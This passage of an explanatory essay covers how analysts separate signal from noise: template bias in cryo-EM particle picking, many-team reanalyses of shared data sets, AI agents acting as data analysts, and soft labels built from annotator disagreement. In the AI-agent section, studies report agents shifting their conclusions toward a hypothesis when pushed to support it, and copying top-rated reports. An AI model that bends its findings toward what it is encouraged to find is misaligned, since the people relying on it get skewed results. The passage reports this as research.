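The remainder r is independent of the match score, so it still averages zero among the patches that the software keeps. The score averaged zero across all patches, but every kept patch scores at least T. The average of the kept patches therefore approaches a multiple of the template x. With T = 4, the multiple is about 4.23.

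The template is almost invisible in any one selected patch. For patches of 36 × 36 pixels, a single selected patch has a correlation of only about 0.12 with the template, but the average of 10,000 selected patches has a correlation above 0.99. A noise patch scores 4 or more only about once in 32,000 times, but an image of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels contains about four million overlapping patches, so about 130 would score that high by chance.

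With several templates, researchers usually sort the selected patches into groups by fitting a bell-curve cluster to each group. Let μ_ℓ be the center of the group that corresponds to template ℓ. Balanov and colleagues prove that, for pure noise of this kind,

μ_ℓ / T → x_ℓ

as first the number of patches and then the threshold grows without limit. Each group's center becomes a copy of a template, apart from its brightness. If the noise in nearby pixels is correlated, the limit is Σx_ℓ/(x_ℓᵀΣx_ℓ), a distorted copy, where Σ is the table of covariances between pixels. At moderate thresholds the groups overlap, and their centers may not match the templates. A stricter threshold lets fewer noise patches through, but those that pass look more like the templates. (The Einstein procedure keeps every image, and its average only resembles the template.)

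Balanov and colleagues gave standard software 200,000 patches picked from pure noise because they matched templates of a molecule. The software produced recognizable views of whichever molecule the templates came from, although it started from random settings. The researchers then added noise with about 25 times the variance of the signal to images of a real enzyme. With templates of the enzyme, the correlation between the reconstruction and the true structure was 0.69. With templates of a ribosome, which has a quite different structure, the correlation was 0.59 and the reconstruction was a hybrid of the two. Neural networks that pick particles have the same weakness. The correlation was 0.24 when the network was trained on the enzyme and 0.08 when it was trained on the ribosome.

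Researchers often check a reconstruction by dividing their images into two halves, reconstructing the molecule from each and seeing whether the results match. This check also failed when Balanov and colleagues tried it on pure noise. The two reconstructions agreed closely because the same templates had selected the patches in both halves. When the researchers picked patches at random, there was almost no agreement. Repeating a method on new data therefore can't expose a bias that the method introduces each time.

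Researchers can guard against this bias by setting the threshold so that the expected share of false picks stays below a chosen limit, though this requires a realistic null model. They can blur the templates so that fine detail in the result can't have come from them. They can also start with software that looks only for blobs of roughly the right size, then use the averages it produces as templates. Some newer methods skip picking and reconstruct the molecule directly from the full images, treating the positions as unknown. Running the whole procedure on simulated noise and checking what appears would also help. Better methods can reduce this bias because its cause is known, but every method of picking particles fails when the signal is weak enough.

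### Many teams, one data set

Analysts often disagree when they choose their own methods. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 soccer players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, and twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The 29 analyses adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables. The analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs and their peers' ratings of their work explained little of the variation in their results.

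In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams a set of brain scans and nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular region was active during a decision task. No two teams analyzed the scans the same way. According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the project, 84% of teams found activity for one hypothesis and 6% for others. For five hypotheses, the share was between 22% and 37%. Teams often disagreed even when their maps of brain activity were highly correlated, so they disagreed partly about how strong activity had to be to count as signal.

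In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), the ecologists Gould, Fraser and colleagues reported a larger project with 174 teams and two data sets. The teams used one to study whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the other to study how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The blue tit analyses consistently pointed to slower growth with more siblings, but the estimated effect ranged from large to almost zero. The eucalyptus estimates ranged from weakly negative to weakly positive, with some extreme values. Gould and colleagues found that neither the teams' methods nor peer reviews of their analyses explained the variation.

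Organizers of such projects may choose questions unusually hard to settle. For a more typical picture, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower, with 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

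Conclusions from experiments held up more often than those from observational data, but larger samples made no visible difference. We would expect sample size not to matter much if analysts are measuring slightly different things. If one method estimates a quantity whose true value is 0.30 and another estimates one whose true value is 0.40, a hundred times as much data will make both estimates more precise but will not make them agree.

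Analysts can agree closely when earlier research points clearly to an answer. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of brain activity measured with light. In one data set, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. Groups agreed less on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in the literature. Well-established effects may be easier to see, but analysts who know what they should find may also choose methods that find it, even in noise.

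### Different questions and different noise

Two teams could give different answers to the red-card question and both be right, because the question has at least two meanings. One is whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall, which needs no adjustment. Another is whether referees treat players differently for the same behavior, which an analyst should answer by adjusting for differences such as playing position.

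Much of the variation disappears once the question is clear. When it is given its second meaning, 486 models of the same data give odds ratios that cluster around 1.2 and 1.3. The models differ only in defensible details, and the standard deviation of their odds ratios is 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams. But the models could all be wrong, because the data don't record how many minutes each player spent on the field or how many fouls he committed.

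AI agents now make such comparisons cheap. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the US stock market, and asked how six features of the market had changed. The table shows how much the agents' estimates varied for three of them, in percentage points a year:

| Feature | Range of the middle half of estimates | Same range among agents that made the same main choice | Main choice | Variation it explained |
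|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| What dealers earn per trade | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that counted dollars typically found that volume grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both results can be true, because fewer shares can be worth more money when the price per share rises. A clearer question would remove nearly all of this disagreement. For dealers' earnings, no single choice explained much of the variation, and agents that made the same main choice still differed considerably.

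Written reviews by other AI agents left the variation in estimates almost unchanged. When Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, estimates moved much closer together in some groups, but mainly because the agents imitated the reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

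Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed most of the ambiguity by telling their agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 analyses of three data sets, including the red-card records, and an AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them as valid. The accepted analyses still disagreed. Some found that people who watch more television news have political positions that fit their ideology more closely, and others found the opposite. The agents controlled for different numbers of variables, combined survey years differently and calculated uncertainty in different ways. These choices affect what an analyst treats as noise, even when the question is the same.

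The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card project, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed plan can therefore make analysts agree, although someone has to choose it.

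Some variation between analyses does not come from judgments about noise. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model could produce different results from the same data and settings. In one task, which record counted as a person's first depended on how a program broke ties when sorting. Stating the tie-breaking rule would prevent this difference.

AI agents may also fail to reproduce some of the disagreement among people. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line by least squares, whereas 58% of the human teams in a similar project used relative changes. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of AI analyses of the red-card data concluded there was an effect, compared with 76% of the human ones. Agents built on similar models may agree because they favor the same methods.

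One remedy is to run every defensible analysis and report them all. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers, producing 1,755 estimates at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Readers can see from this that they have to choose between the definitions, but not which one is right.

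Analysts can also disagree about whether the data contain an answer. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports on 71 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data. Settling that dispute might take better data rather than more careful analysis of the same data.

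### When annotators disagree

Annotators who label examples for machine learning separate signal from noise one example at a time. The usual practice is to treat disagreement among them as error and keep the majority's answer. This works well for careless mistakes. If five annotators each choose the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time.

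Many benchmarks contain labeling errors. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets with a program, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the sets. In the ImageNet validation set, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, enough to affect which of two networks appears better.

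A majority vote is less suitable when an image is ambiguous. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how much annotators disagree, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement. CIFAR-10H contains 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, or about 51 for each. Suppose 30 of 50 annotators label a blurry animal a cat and 20 label it a dog. The estimated share for "cat" is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.07. With 5,000 similar annotators, the standard error would fall to 0.007, but the share would stay near 0.60.

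*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that replacing such votes with a single label forces a network to be falsely certain. The alternative is to train on the whole distribution, known as a soft label, by minimizing

Σ p(c) log₂ [1/q(c)]

where p(c) is the share of annotators who chose category c and q(c) is the network's probability for it. For the blurry animal, a network that gives "cat" 60% has a loss of 0.97 bits. One that gives "cat" 99% has a loss of 2.67 bits, because it is badly wrong about the 20 people who saw a dog.

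A network can also learn the distribution from ordinary labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing a new label for each image on every pass through the data, in proportion to the annotators' votes. The network would see the blurry animal labeled "cat" on about 60% of passes. On average this gives the same training objective as the soft label, but the individual updates vary more, especially for images that annotators disagree on. The paper also shuffles the vote distributions among the images as a control. Any benefit that remains after shuffling can't come from information about which images are ambiguous.

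Soft labels can improve a network's accuracy, but collecting them also corrects old labelling mistakes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by training networks on the original labels of digit images, then on the majority's choice among new labels, and then on the full distribution of new labels. For a collection with many ambiguous digits, going from the majority's choice to the full distribution raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. The benefit was smaller for MNIST, a standard collection whose original labels were already reliable. Accuracy was measured against the most common human answer, so the minority's votes helped networks predict the majority's choice.

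Language models can supply label distributions more cheaply than people can, but they cannot yet fully replace people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that earlier work found that patterns of disagreement in models' labels only partly match those in people's, and that the match varies by model.

A soft label mixes careless clicks with real differences of opinion, and it doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators call an email polite. Every annotator might be unsure, or most might be certain but have different standards. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases, because unsure people often change their answers. Clearer instructions could reduce the disagreement, but defining politeness as using the word "please" would also change the question.

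When people understand the question and still judge differently, the result depends on whom the researchers ask. If 80% of one group and 40% of another call an email polite, a sample with equal numbers from each group will give an overall figure of 60%. A sample with three times as many people from the first group will give 70%. More labels would make either figure more precise, but the researchers would still have to choose the mix of people.
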